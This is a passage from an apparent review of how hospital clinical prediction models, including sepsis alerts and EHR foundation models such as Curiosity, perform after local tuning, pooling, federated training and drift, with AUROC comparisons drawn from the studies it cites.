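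The best indication of how version 2 performs without tuning comes from Tufts Medicine, a network of three hospitals in the Boston area. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*) ran the standard version there on 31,951 hospitalisations and found an AUROC of 0.86, well within the range of the four tuned systems. At Mass General Brigham, also in Boston, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.89 for a copy trained on about 250,000 local encounters. The gap of 0.03 is only a rough guide to the effect of tuning, because the two groups studied different patients and scored them somewhat differently. Still, the small gap suggests that hospitals could get much of the improvement over version 1 without retraining.

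Differences in AUROC between the four systems are also poor evidence about tuning, because case mix can raise AUROC at one site. Half of MetroHealth's patients left within about five hours, and many were probably at obviously low risk, which makes them easy to rank below someone with sepsis. At Michigan and Oregon, patients stayed longer, and more of the sepsis began after they had left the emergency department, when it is harder to predict.

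This effect can be strong even for a single model. At Mass General Brigham, the model's AUROC was 0.89 across 198,494 encounters, 68% of which were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. That drop of 0.14 is larger than the difference between MetroHealth and Michigan. Version 1's AUROC also varied by 0.19 across the four systems Wong and colleagues studied, though no hospital had tuned it.

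### The same scores can give different results

A model's measured accuracy also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues tested the same scores against three definitions. AUROC was 0.94 for SEP-1, which Medicare uses to measure hospital quality, 0.89 for Sepsis-3, and 0.85 for the Adult Sepsis Event, which US health authorities use for surveillance. That 0.09 range is as large as most of the leads that in-house models had over Epic's, so a comparison between two sepsis models means little unless both are tested against the same definition.

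The model did best on the SEP-1 definition of sepsis, even though the hospitals had trained it on Sepsis-3. Half of the Adult Sepsis Events began within 1.7 hours of arrival, compared with 5.8 hours for SEP-1. The model therefore had less information for predicting Adult Sepsis Events, which may partly explain the difference.

Local training did not make the scores reliable as probabilities. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was about 5 percentage points for Sepsis-3, more than the 2.9% of encounters that had sepsis. Taking the highest of many scores from each stay may have inflated the predicted risks. A single threshold also did not suit every group of patients. The threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 9 for all encounters but 18 for patients admitted from the emergency department.

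Tuttle and colleagues show that a model's measured performance depends heavily on how researchers count its predictions. Their patient-level test used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients with sepsis, and the highest score from the whole stay for patients without it. This method ignores false alarms that septic patients set off earlier in their stay. It also leaves little time for false alarms in many of the other patients, half of whom went home within 4.7 hours.

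The prediction-level test covered each stay hour by hour, starting two hours after admission. At each hour, the researchers took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They then averaged the hourly results.

| Untuned version 2 at Tufts | Patient-level | Prediction-level |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV at a score of 25 | 14.5% | 4% |
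| False alerts for each correct one | 6 | 24 |

When the researchers simulated muting further alerts for eight hours after each alert, AUROC fell to 0.53. A likely reason is that an early false alert can mute a later correct one.

Dutta and colleagues' locally trained copy had a prediction-level AUROC of 0.84, also for sepsis within eight hours. The whole difference from Tuttle and colleagues' 0.62 should not be attributed to tuning. Tuttle and colleagues compared patients who had been in hospital for the same length of time and left out the earliest hours, when many cases begin. Dutta and colleagues appear to have pooled predictions from all stages of a stay, which makes ranking easier.

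### A Stanford model in Toronto and Boston

*A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* (Guo, Fries and colleagues, 2024) is a better-controlled test of local adjustment. It used a model that Stanford had pretrained on the structured records of 2.57 million patients. The model learned to predict the next code in a patient's sequence of diagnoses, drugs, tests and procedures.

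The researchers tested the model at SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, and on MIMIC-IV. First they used the model unchanged to turn each patient's history into a list of numbers, and trained a logistic regression on those numbers with local labels. Then they repeated this after continuing the model's pretraining on each hospital's records. For comparison, they trained gradient-boosted trees on local data and pretrained a model of the same design from scratch at each site. The eight tasks were to predict death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, readmission, and five dangerous laboratory results, such as very low blood sugar.

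| Average AUROC over eight tasks | SickKids | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees, trained locally | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| Stanford model, no further pretraining | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| Stanford model, pretraining continued locally | 0.901 | 0.848 |
| Same design, pretrained locally from scratch | 0.900 | 0.850 |

Continuing the pretraining on local records added about 0.02 at both sites, and the Stanford model then performed about as well as the models built from scratch. It reached that level using only 10% of the SickKids records or 40% of those in MIMIC. NYU's researchers had found something similar with notes, when a model pretrained partly in Florida matched NYUTron after fine-tuning.

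The averages make the lead over the trees look more secure than it is. At SickKids, nearly half of the lead comes from predicting very low blood sodium, which only 92 of 37,960 patients had, and about 14 of those patients would have been in the test set. At both hospitals, the trees predicted long stays better than every version of the Stanford model. Length of stay depends on how a hospital runs, and the Stanford model may have lost some local detail because it ignores codes that aren't in its vocabulary. At SickKids, it processed about half as many coded events as the model built there.

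The adapted model has a much clearer advantage when labels are scarce. In an earlier version of the study (Guo et al., 2023), it averaged 0.850 at SickKids and 0.798 on MIMIC when trained on 128 labelled patients per task, usually half with the outcome and half without. Trees trained on the same patients reached 0.752 and 0.710. The adapted model almost matched trees trained on all the data, while using fewer than 1% of the labelled training examples.

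However, a hospital would need more than 128 records to repeat this. Only 0.6% of the SickKids patients died in hospital, so finding 64 deaths would mean searching about 11,000 admissions. The researchers also used their full validation sets of thousands of labelled patients to choose each model's settings. Needing fewer labels therefore helps most when a clinician has to read charts to assign each one, and least for outcomes such as death that the record system already stores.

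Training on equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome also makes predicted risks far too high. Guo and colleagues corrected this with a formula that amounts to changing the intercept. If p is the prediction and r is the true rate of the outcome, the corrected odds are:

p_new / (1 − p_new) = [p / (1 − p)] × [r / (1 − r)]

With a death rate of 0.6%, a prediction of 50% becomes 0.6%, and one of 90% becomes about 5%.

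Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026) later gave the Stanford model a harder test in *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, using it to predict length of stay at a hospital in Pavia, Italy. They trained the final predictor on local patients but did not continue the model's pretraining. The Stanford model explained 33% of the variation in length of stay (R²) in rehabilitation and 16% in oncology, compared with 36% and 17% for local models that simply counted codes.

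It came that close even though the team could match only 36% of the Italian drug codes to its vocabulary, compared with 98% of the diagnosis codes. Continued pretraining might have closed the remaining gap, as it did in Toronto and Boston, but a hospital whose codes aren't in the model's vocabulary would first have to translate them.

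## Can pooled records from many hospitals replace local training?

Pooled records are a good substitute for local training at a hospital with fewer than a few thousand suitable patients. A hospital with tens of thousands gains very little from adding other hospitals' data, and a model trained only on those data usually does worse than the hospital's own. Most of the evidence for this comes from intensive care. The largest pooled models are Epic's Curiosity series, which were trained on records from more than 100 million patients. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of them with an in-house model.

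### Variance against bias

A model trained on few patients depends heavily on which patients happened to be in the sample. This source of error, called variance, shrinks as the hospital adds patients. A model trained on other hospitals' patients has a second source of error, called bias, because those hospitals treat different people in different ways. Adding more outside patients does not remove this bias.

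Even the simplest model, a single rate, shows the trade-off between local and pooled data. Suppose 15% of patients in some group return within 30 days at one hospital, but only 12% do across a huge pool of hospitals. An estimate from n local patients has a typical error of √(0.15 × 0.85 / n). The pooled estimate has almost no sampling error but is 3 points too low for this hospital. A weighted average of the two can be more accurate than either. If b is the pool's bias and v is the variance of the local estimate, the best weight for the local estimate is b² / (b² + v).

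| Local patients | Typical error, local only | Error, pool only | Typical error, best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.0 points | 3.0 points | 2.6 points |
| 150 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 0.4 |

The local estimate becomes more accurate than the pooled one at about 140 patients. If the pool's rate were 14%, it would take about 1,300 patients. A real prediction model estimates hundreds or thousands of quantities from the same patients, so it needs far more patients, especially when the outcome is rare. Local training should therefore work better for common outcomes that depend on a hospital's routines, such as length of stay, while pooling should work better for rare diseases and small hospitals.

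### Leaving a hospital out of the pool

Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, combined 334,812 intensive-care stays from four databases: one Dutch, one Swiss, MIMIC-IV, and eICU, which covers 208 US hospitals. They trained neural networks to predict death from the first 24 hours of data, and to predict kidney injury or sepsis within the next six hours. The table compares networks trained on the test database with networks trained on the other three. For each outcome, it shows the databases where locally trained networks scored lowest and highest.

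| AUROC | Trained on the same database | Trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Death, Swiss | 0.842 | 0.791 |
| Death, MIMIC-IV | 0.861 | 0.833 |
| Kidney injury, Swiss | 0.826 | 0.683 |
| Kidney injury, Dutch | 0.885 | 0.856 |
| Sepsis, eICU | 0.741 | 0.711 |
| Sepsis, MIMIC-IV | 0.816 | 0.787 |

Locally trained networks scored higher than pooled ones in all six comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.05 in five of them. The local scores in the paper's abstract differ by up to 0.02 from the ones used here, so the smaller gaps are approximate. The pooled networks also often overestimated risk, but a hospital could correct this by recalibrating them.

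Pooling did protect against training on a poorly matched database. One network's score fell by 0.21 when it was trained on the Dutch database and tested on eICU, whereas a network trained on pooled data usually did about as well as the best network trained on any single outside database. Rockenschaub and colleagues report that Moor and colleagues had earlier seen a similar pattern for sepsis. The sepsis models' performance fell most when they were trained on European patients and tested on American ones, and combining several models reduced the drop.

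Special training methods designed to find patterns shared by all hospitals were less useful. One of them raised the pooled score for kidney injury in the Swiss database from 0.683 to 0.754, but lowered it in the other three.

An outside model can maintain its AUROC at a new hospital and still perform worse than a model trained there. A sepsis network trained on eICU scored 0.749 on eICU and 0.769 on MIMIC-IV, but a network trained on MIMIC-IV scored about 0.82 on MIMIC-IV. Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend training a local model for comparison whenever there are enough patients.

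Few hospitals would leave their own records out of a pool. When the researchers trained networks on all four databases, including the training portion of the test database, the networks generally did as well as or better than those trained on one database.

### How many local patients the pool is worth

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, a 2025 study, predicted kidney injury, circulatory failure and two blood results in several intensive-care databases. For five of its main databases, outside records were as useful as records from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients. Once 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available, the outside records no longer improved the predictions.

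Outside records were far less useful for unusual populations. In PICdb, a database of children in intensive care, they were only as useful as data from about 100 local patients for predicting either blood result. A specialist hospital may therefore gain little from pooled general-hospital records, however large the pool.

These figures may also explain why an early study favoured pooling. *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* (Johnson, Pollard and Naumann, 2018) found that one model trained across many eICU hospitals transferred well to others, even compared with a model retrained on each hospital's own data. After Rockenschaub and colleagues removed children and patients with too little data, eICU averaged about 880 stays per hospital, which is below the range where local training would be expected to do better. Its 208 hospitals are also all in the US,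 so most of them probably have a close match in the database.

### Training together without sharing records

Hospitals often can't pool records because of privacy law or their own policies. In federated learning, they train a shared model while each keeps its records. A central server sends every hospital the same model, and each hospital trains its copy on its own patients. The hospitals send back the updated parameters, and the server averages them and starts another round. In the standard method, federated averaging, larger hospitals count for more:

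new parameters = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + nₖwₖ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ)

Here w₁ is the first hospital's parameter set and n₁ is its number of training patients. The result is weighted towards the largest hospital, so federated learning has the same bias problem as pooling.

*Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on 122,251 intensive-care stays. About 54% came from Northwestern Medicine, 28% from MIMIC-IV and 18% from the University of Chicago. Like the Stanford model tested in Toronto, the paper's model learned to predict the next event in a patient's record. Simpler classifiers used its output to predict 12 outcomes, including death and the need for a ventilator.

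Federated averaging performed almost as well as training on pooled records and made most of its gains within five to ten rounds. But even pooling all three sites' records helped little. With longer training, it raised the average AUROC from 0.810, when each site used only its own records, to 0.816. All three systems had plenty of data. When Burkhart and colleagues reduced the local data, the shared model helped most at the smallest sizes, and local models became competitive at about 3,000 training examples, which is within the range of 1,500 to 15,000 from the study of how much outside records help.

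A model can also learn from hospitals one after another. The Rajpurkar Lab at Harvard, which works on medical images, reports a 2026 test of this approach at 23 hospitals in 12 countries. A single model that kept training as new data arrived (continual learning) beat locally fine-tuned models at 21 of 22 hospitals. This is stronger evidence for sharing than the intensive-care results, but images differ less between hospitals than records of orders and codes do, and many hospitals have few labelled images.

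### Do record models transfer better than trees?

In the Burkhart study, pretraining helped models keep their performance at other health systems. When a pretrained model from one health system predicted outcomes at another, the average AUROC was 0.785, which was 0.025 below the local figure. The AUROC for gradient-boosted trees fell from 0.793 to 0.715. Experts had first mapped all the records to a common format, which probably helped, but the trees had that advantage too.

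*FoMoH* (2025), a benchmark for models of structured records, reported a much worse result without such close matching. It took a model pretrained on Stanford records and tested it unchanged at Columbia University's medical centre in New York, with a simple classifier trained on Columbia labels. The Stanford model consistently did worse than the same design pretrained at Columbia, and worse than a model trained only for the task. By contrast, Guo and colleagues had found that another Stanford model beat locally trained tree-based models on average in Toronto and Boston.

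Differences in record-keeping are a likely reason for the poor result. Columbia's patients averaged 118.4 distinct events a year, compared with 28.6 at Stanford, so the model was tested on records about four times as dense as those it was trained on. A model pretrained on records from many hospitals should handle such differences better, because its training data includes several styles of record-keeping.

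### Epic's Curiosity models

Epic's Cosmos database is by far the largest pool in these studies, with 310 million patients from 2,358 hospitals, according to Epic. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) used a subset with 118 million adults and 115 billion medical events to build three models, originally called Comet, with 62 million, 119 million and 1 billion parameters.

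Curiosity treats a patient's record as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drug orders, test results, procedures and gaps in time. It predicts the next code, adds it to the record and repeats, which produces one possible future. To estimate the risk of readmission, researchers generate many futures and count them:

risk = futures with a readmission / (futures with a readmission + futures that reach day 30 without one)

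Suppose that 12 of 80 futures contain a readmission, 64 reach day 30 without one, and 4 hit the length limit first. The estimated risk is 12/76, or 16%, excluding the 4 unfinished futures. Excluding them raises the estimate slightly, because a future that stops early still counts if it already contains a readmission. The method is attractive mainly because the same futures can be used to answer many questions without task-specific training.

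The largest model matched or beat the best task-specific model on most of 78 tasks. For readmission, it scored 0.770 against 0.717, and it led on four of five tasks involving flare-ups of chronic disease, such as asthma attacks. But for patients treated for high cholesterol, it did worse on every diagnosis outcome, including heart attack and stroke, and Waxler and colleagues could not explain why. Its predictions for these patients were still useful, with an AUROC of 0.93 for a diagnosis of chronic heart failure within a year.

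It also had a lower AUROC than the task-specific models on five of six tasks that involved predicting who would develop a disease for the first time. Here the counting method is a plausible cause. Fewer than 1.5% of patients developed each disease, but with 60 futures per patient, the smallest nonzero risk the model could estimate was 1.7%, so many patients must have tied at zero. Waxler and colleagues found that generating more futures improved these scores.

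### The rivals were pooled models too

Waxler and colleagues trained the task-specific models on Cosmos as well, with up to 5 million patient histories per task. The study therefore compares two ways of using the same pooled records, and it doesn't include a model that a single hospital trained on its own patients.

The models compared with Curiosity were also weaker than they could have been. The strongest were usually gradient-boosted trees, which were given counts of how often each code appeared in the record. Curiosity's vocabulary uses one code for the name of a blood test and a separate, generic code for how high the result was. The counts therefore showed that a patient had several creatinine tests and several high results, but not whether the creatinine was high. The trees also had no information about when events happened. A hospital team would normally give its trees the latest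 value of each test.

The study doesn't show how well Curiosity would transfer to a new hospital either. Waxler and colleagues set aside a random tenth of patients for testing, so the test patients came from the same health systems as the training patients. Curiosity's readmission score of 0.770 is about the same as Lang1's at NYU, but the two models predicted readmission for different patients.

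The most likely weakness of such a model is that it misses local detail. *Suicide attempt risk in autism*, a study based on Cosmos, describes how each site maps its own values to standard vocabularies before sending records. Curiosity doesn't read clinical notes, and its original vocabulary has no code for the hospital, so it has to infer local habits from the patient's earlier record. It therefore can't use the kind of information that helped Stanford's cancer model or Vanderbilt's pager model.

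### The 2026 version, and what hospitals have found

Epic's newer model has 4.3 billion parameters and was trained on records from a dataset of 191 million patients that now includes children. In *Curiosity-0826-4B*, Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026) report an AUROC of 0.799 for adult readmission, compared with 0.772 for the earlier model and 0.719 for a task-specific one. The average error in predicting length of stay fell only from 2.85 to 2.77 days, though the new model was not given the patient's main diagnosis. The two versions performed about equally at predicting first diagnoses of disease.

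For patients entering hospital, the new model also predicted death within 30 days with an AUROC of 0.942. Its AUROC for predicting sickle cell crisis in adults with the disease was 0.915. Few hospitals see enough adults with sickle cell disease to train a good model alone, so pooling records should help most here, but the study included no local model for comparison.

A model can rank patients correctly by risk and still misestimate how large those risks are. Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) argues that if 60 of 100 simulated futures contain a readmission, the patient's real risk isn't necessarily 60%. It calls for checking calibration and testing on fundamentally different populations. Nagarathnam and colleagues compared predicted with actual deaths, but only across the whole pool. If a model predicts 15% at two equally large hospitals where the true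 rates are 10% and 20%, its predictions match the combined rate but are wrong at each hospital. Nigam Shah, one of the Stanford critics, is also an author of the new Curiosity paper, which says that hospitals still need to validate and calibrate the model locally.

In February 2026, Epic opened Curiosity to researchers at organisations that contribute to Cosmos, according to Epic's *A Discussion About Curiosity—and the Future of Healthcare AI* (2026). By early December, no health system appeared to have published an independent evaluation of the model. The new paper has authors from Stanford, Yale, NYU, UC San Diego and the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, but most of the team are Epic staff, and the tests again use patients pooled from many hospitals.

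A hospital in Cosmos that runs its own test of Curiosity will have to choose patients carefully, because the model has probably trained on most of the hospital's older records. The training data for both versions end in April 2025, so only later outcomes are certain to be new to the model.

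## How does a model overfit to one hospital's patients, and does it matter?

A model can overfit to one hospital by memorising chance patterns in a small sample, which makes its predictions worse even for new patients in the same hospital. It can also learn patterns that are real there but absent elsewhere. These can improve its predictions at that hospital, so a hospital that will use the model only on its own patients may reasonably accept them. The patterns may stop holding, though, if the hospital's equipment, staff or patients change.

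### Small samples and local habits

Suppose a hospital trains a model on 200 patients, ten of whom died, using several hundred inputs. Some inputs will closely match the deaths by chance. For example, nine of the ten patients who died might have been born on even-numbered days. A flexible model will use that coincidence, which will make its predictions less accurate for new patients, even at the same hospital. Temporal validation exposes this kind of overfitting, as does any test on patients the developers left out of training.

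Overfitting to one hospital's patients can be a serious problem even at hospitals that do many operations. *Exploring the limits of localization* (Cao, Balczewski and colleagues, 2026) reports on models that predicted kidney injury after heart surgery at 23 US hospitals, which averaged about 1,900 training cases each. Models trained at a single hospital scored 0.770 on later patients from the same hospital, compared with 0.856 for a model trained on all the hospitals' cases. The single-hospital model was not the best choice at any of the 23 hospitals.

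A local habit is harder to detect because it will probably continue. If one ward always orders a certain test for its sickest patients, a model can learn that pattern however many patients it trains on. The pattern will still hold when the model is tested on later patients from the same hospital, so the problem will show up only if the model is tested elsewhere or the ward changes its practice.

### A scanner that predicts pneumonia

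Portable X-ray machines are used for patients who are too ill to travel to the radiology department. Suppose that hospital A uses one for 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of other patients, while hospital B uses one for half of each group. Suppose also that a model gives every portable image the same high score and every other image the same low score, regardless of what the lungs look like. The AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one patient who has pneumonia and one who doesn't, in which the patient with pneumonia gets the higher score, with ties counted as half. The model's AUROC would be 0.80 at hospital A and 0.50 at hospital B, which is no better than chance.

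| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia patient ranks higher | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Tie (same type of scanner) | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 |
| AUROC | 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |

The model would score 0.80 at hospital A this year and next year, whether it was trained on a thousand images or a million. Its predicted probabilities would also be accurate there. If 10% of hospital A's patients have pneumonia, 31% of those with portable images have it, compared with 3% of the rest. At hospital B, where the overall rate is the same, 10% of patients in each group have pneumonia, so the model's predictions would be useless there. They would be just as useless at hospital A if it started using portable scanners for everyone.

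Researchers call this shortcut learning. The best-known medical example is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network in Indiana. The researchers stopped training each neural network when its results on held-out images stopped improving and tested it only on images it hadn't seen, so ordinary overfitting can't explain the performance losses.

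| AUROC for pneumonia | Mount Sinai images | NIH images | Indiana images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Trained at NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Trained at both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

On a combined test set from Mount Sinai and NIH, the network trained at both scored 0.931, far above its score at either one. It could score higher on the combined set because 34% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, compared with 1% of NIH's. Ranking patients only by hospital scored 0.861. A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of images from each, partly from metal markers that technicians place at the edge of the picture.

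The score therefore fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana more because the home score was inflated than because the shortcut did harm. The network trained at both hospitals had the highest score of the three networks in Indiana, though only 39 images there showed pneumonia and the differences could be due to chance.

A further experiment by Zech and colleagues gives better evidence that the shortcut causes the gap. They built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the network scored 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, its score rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals' images and fell to 0.641 on Indiana's.

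Training at one hospital doesn't remove the problem. A network could identify whether each portable image came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its wards, because the two used different manufacturers' scanners and one stored its images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41% against 33%), so a model could have improved its pneumonia predictions by recognising where an image was taken.

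These networks are old and used images shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels. Newer models may rely less on such cues, but more capable models are also better at detecting them.

### Shortcuts in patient records

Many inputs in a hospital record reflect what staff already suspect. A doctor who orders a lactate test is probably worried about the patient, so the order is informative before the result comes back. *Toward universal representations of the living* describes a hypothetical early-warning model that does very well at its own hospital by exploiting how often staff order tests and check vital signs. A real example is Epic's first sepsis model, which used antibiotic orders as an input. If the hospital changes its rules on testing, the same input will mean something different. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) calls this a clinical presence shift, in which a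 hospital changes what it records and when, while its patients and their illnesses stay the same.

Predictions of death can also depend on local decisions. *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning* (Futoma, Simons and colleagues, 2020) points out that many deaths in intensive care follow a decision to stop treatment. A model that predicts death there is largely predicting that decision, which depends on the patient's wishes as well as how ill they are.

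The way a hospital records data can reverse the relationship a model learns between a measurement and a patient's risk of death. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) compared intensive-care models trained at Dresden's university hospital with models trained on MIMIC-IV, a dataset from Boston. Dresden's records showed much lower inhaled oxygen concentrations, probably because staff there entered 21%, the level in ordinary air, for patients not on a ventilator. A low value predicted a lower risk of death in the Dresden models but a higher risk in the Boston models.

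Albumin, a blood protein, also had opposite effects in the two sets of models, although its values were distributed similarly at both hospitals. A hospital that only compared its patients' values with those in the training data would have missed this difference.

Hospitals can also define the outcome differently. At Mount Sinai, an X-ray counted as pneumonia if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which is one reason the rate was so high. A model trained on those labels partly learns to predict when Mount Sinai's radiologists mention pneumonia.

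The training data may also include too few patients of some kinds. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, fine-tuned NYUTron to predict readmission from admission notes and compared its results at four hospitals in one New York system. Two of the hospitals supplied more than four-fifths of the words in the pretraining data. The model did worse at hospitals with fewer labelled notes and among patients who were older, had more chronic illnesses or had government insurance.

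Lack of data may not fully explain the drop in performance. Older people with many illnesses tend to have similar, high risks of readmission, which makes them harder for any model to rank. But fine-tuning separately for each hospital raised AUROC by 0.25% to 11.74%, with the largest gains where data were scarce, so some of the loss was avoidable. The largest gain is probably also the least certain, because a hospital with few notes for training has few for testing.

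### How much accuracy a move costs

The broadest evidence comes from intensive care. Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, found 572 studies of models that predict deterioration from structured records. Only 84 included external validation. In those studies, AUROC was on average 0.037 lower in external tests than in internal ones, falling by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of cases and rising by more than 0.05 in 5.5%.

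The average probably overstates how much performance a model loses at a new hospital. When a study tried several algorithms, the reviewers used the one that scored best in internal testing. That score is partly luck, so it would tend to fall in any new test, even at the same hospital. Differences in case mix also account for some of the change, and they can raise or lower the score. And 83% of the 84 studies used MIMIC or eICU, so the average reflects a few databases more than hospitals in general.

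A single external test can mislead a buyer. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a systematic review, lists a model that scored 0.720 in its internal test and 0.577 and 0.798 in two external tests. A developer who had run only the second external test would have called the model robust.

Losses also depend on the task. Models that predicted death lost 0.06 to 0.12 when moved between Dresden and Boston, in either direction. Models that predicted length of stay lost 0.15 to 0.20 when moved from Boston to Dresden, but only 0.01 to 0.09 when moved from Dresden to Boston. Bohlen and colleagues found that logistic regression usually lost the least and a neural network the most. Simple models are less able to fit patterns specific to one hospital, though boosted trees were often more accurate at the hospital where they were trained. Lang1 also predicted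 readmission better at NYU than it later did on Boston patients.

A model may not transfer safely between hospitals, even within the same health system. *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* (Ren, Park and colleagues, 2025) trained neural networks at two University of Florida hospitals, in Gainesville and Jacksonville, and tested each on later operations at both. The table shows results for four of the nine outcomes, using predictions made before surgery.

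| AUROC | Gainesville patients, Gainesville model | Gainesville patients, Jacksonville model | Jacksonville patients, Jacksonville model | Jacksonville patients, Gainesville model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 48 hours in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Sepsis | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Wound complications | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

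Jacksonville's model was trained on about a third as many operations as Gainesville's, which may partly explain why it did poorly in Gainesville. The wound result supports this explanation, because Gainesville's model beat Jacksonville's even on Jacksonville's patients.

The two hospitals' records also differed in completeness. The code for the main procedure, which the models relied on to predict long stays in intensive care, was missing for 5% of Gainesville's training operations and 36% of Jacksonville's. Ren and colleagues found that the code was missing in 38% to 53% of the cases that the Gainesville model got wrong and a jointly trained model got right. The low end of that range is barely above Jacksonville's 36%, so missing codes are only part of the explanation.

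Adding measurements taken during surgery, such as heart rate and blood pressure, narrowed some gaps and widened others. For long stays in intensive care, the Gainesville model's deficit in Jacksonville fell from 0.07 to 0.04, and the Jacksonville model's deficit in Gainesville fell from 0.11 to 0.05. But the Jacksonville model's deficit in Gainesville grew from 0.09 to 0.11 for sepsis and from 0.04 to 0.07 for death in hospital.

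### Does a local model need to travel?

Futoma and colleagues argue that overfitting to one hospital's patients often doesn't matter. They imagine a large hospital that builds a model to find patients at high risk of a contagious diarrhoeal infection, and staff use it successfully to prevent outbreaks. A rural partner hospital then adopts the model and gets poor results, because the large hospital has a programme to control antibiotic use and the rural one doesn't. The large hospital still has no reason to stop using the model.

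They argue more broadly that local practice is often highly predictive. A model restricted to patterns that hold at every hospital loses some of that information, and may end up mediocre at many hospitals instead of good at one. Vendors have a financial reason to prefer a single model for everyone because it spreads development costs.

Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, takes a similar view in Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don't Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022). He expects models based purely on biology to work the same way for all people, but for other models he would have hospitals share the method and train their own. Futoma and colleagues also think that hospitals could reuse another site's method of preparing data, training and monitoring even when they can't reuse its model.

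This argument is right about the decision the large hospital faces, but it is weaker as a reason not to test elsewhere, because a hospital's own conditions change. In the infection example, ending the antibiotic programme would make the large hospital more like the rural one. Futoma and colleagues accept this and say that staff would then need to update the model. But staff would first have to know that the model depends on the programme, and they would learn this from the model's failure at the rural hospital. Testing at another hospital can therefore show how a model might fail if conditions change at home.

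Health systems also acquire hospitals, and a model built locally becomes an outside model at each new one. The Florida results suggest how much accuracy it could lose there. Rockenschaub and colleagues add that few developers build a model solely for their own hospital, so most models should be tested at a range of hospitals.

A model can perform poorly for a small group of patients without anyone noticing. If a group makes up 3% of a hospital's patients, poor predictions for that group will barely change the hospital-wide AUROC. Rahman and colleagues note that the original NYUTron study found weaker results for Black patients and for people over 80. Retesting on the same hospital's patients will reveal such gaps only if the hospital reports results for each group, and for rare groups it may need other hospitals' patients to get a reliable figure.

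A model can rely on a shortcut and still test as accurate, both at the hospital where it was trained and at others. Many X-rays in the NIH collection that show a collapsed lung also show the chest tube that doctors inserted to treat it, so a model could learn to detect the tube instead. Because doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs that way, the model might do well at other hospitals, but it would miss untreated patients in the emergency department, who most need the diagnosis. Developers can catch this only by checking what the model relies on, or by testing it on patients at the point where staff would use it.

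### Drift over time

A model can lose accuracy over time even if it isn't moved to another hospital, as NYUTron did in its live trial and EuroSCORE did over a decade of heart surgery. Deliberate improvements in care can also cause this drift. Futoma and colleagues give the example of gentler ventilator settings, which raised survival in intensive care and so affected models built on earlier patients.

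Drift can reduce a model's performance much more for some patients than for others. At the Toronto hospital that changed its use of the BNP blood test, AUROC for predicting death fell by 0.26 among patients with diseases of the nervous system, twice as much as among patients with respiratory disease.

Hospitals often learn outcomes too late to quickly notice when a model's performance declines, so Subasri and colleagues built a detector that doesn't need them. It compares the model's outputs for recent patients with its outputs for earlier ones, and a statistical test signals when the two sets differ too much. In a simulation covering March 2019 to August 2020, retraining on the previous 60 days of data when the test signaled worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule. Training for too long on recent patients made the model lose what it had learned from earlier ones.

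The paper reports that updating raised AUROC by 0.44 over an unchanged model during the COVID-19 pandemic. That is probably a misprint, since the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less. Also, if treatment improves while patients look the same on arrival, the predicted risks will become too high, but the detector won't flag the problem because the model's outputs won't change.

### When an alert works, the data change

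A successful alert itself causes drift. Suppose a model flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients. Without intervention, 30% of the flagged patients and 3% of the other 9,000 would deteriorate. Once staff see the alerts, they prevent half of the deteriorations among flagged patients.

| | Staff do not see alerts | Staff act on alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 300 | 150 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 270 | 270 |
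| PPV | 30% | 15% |
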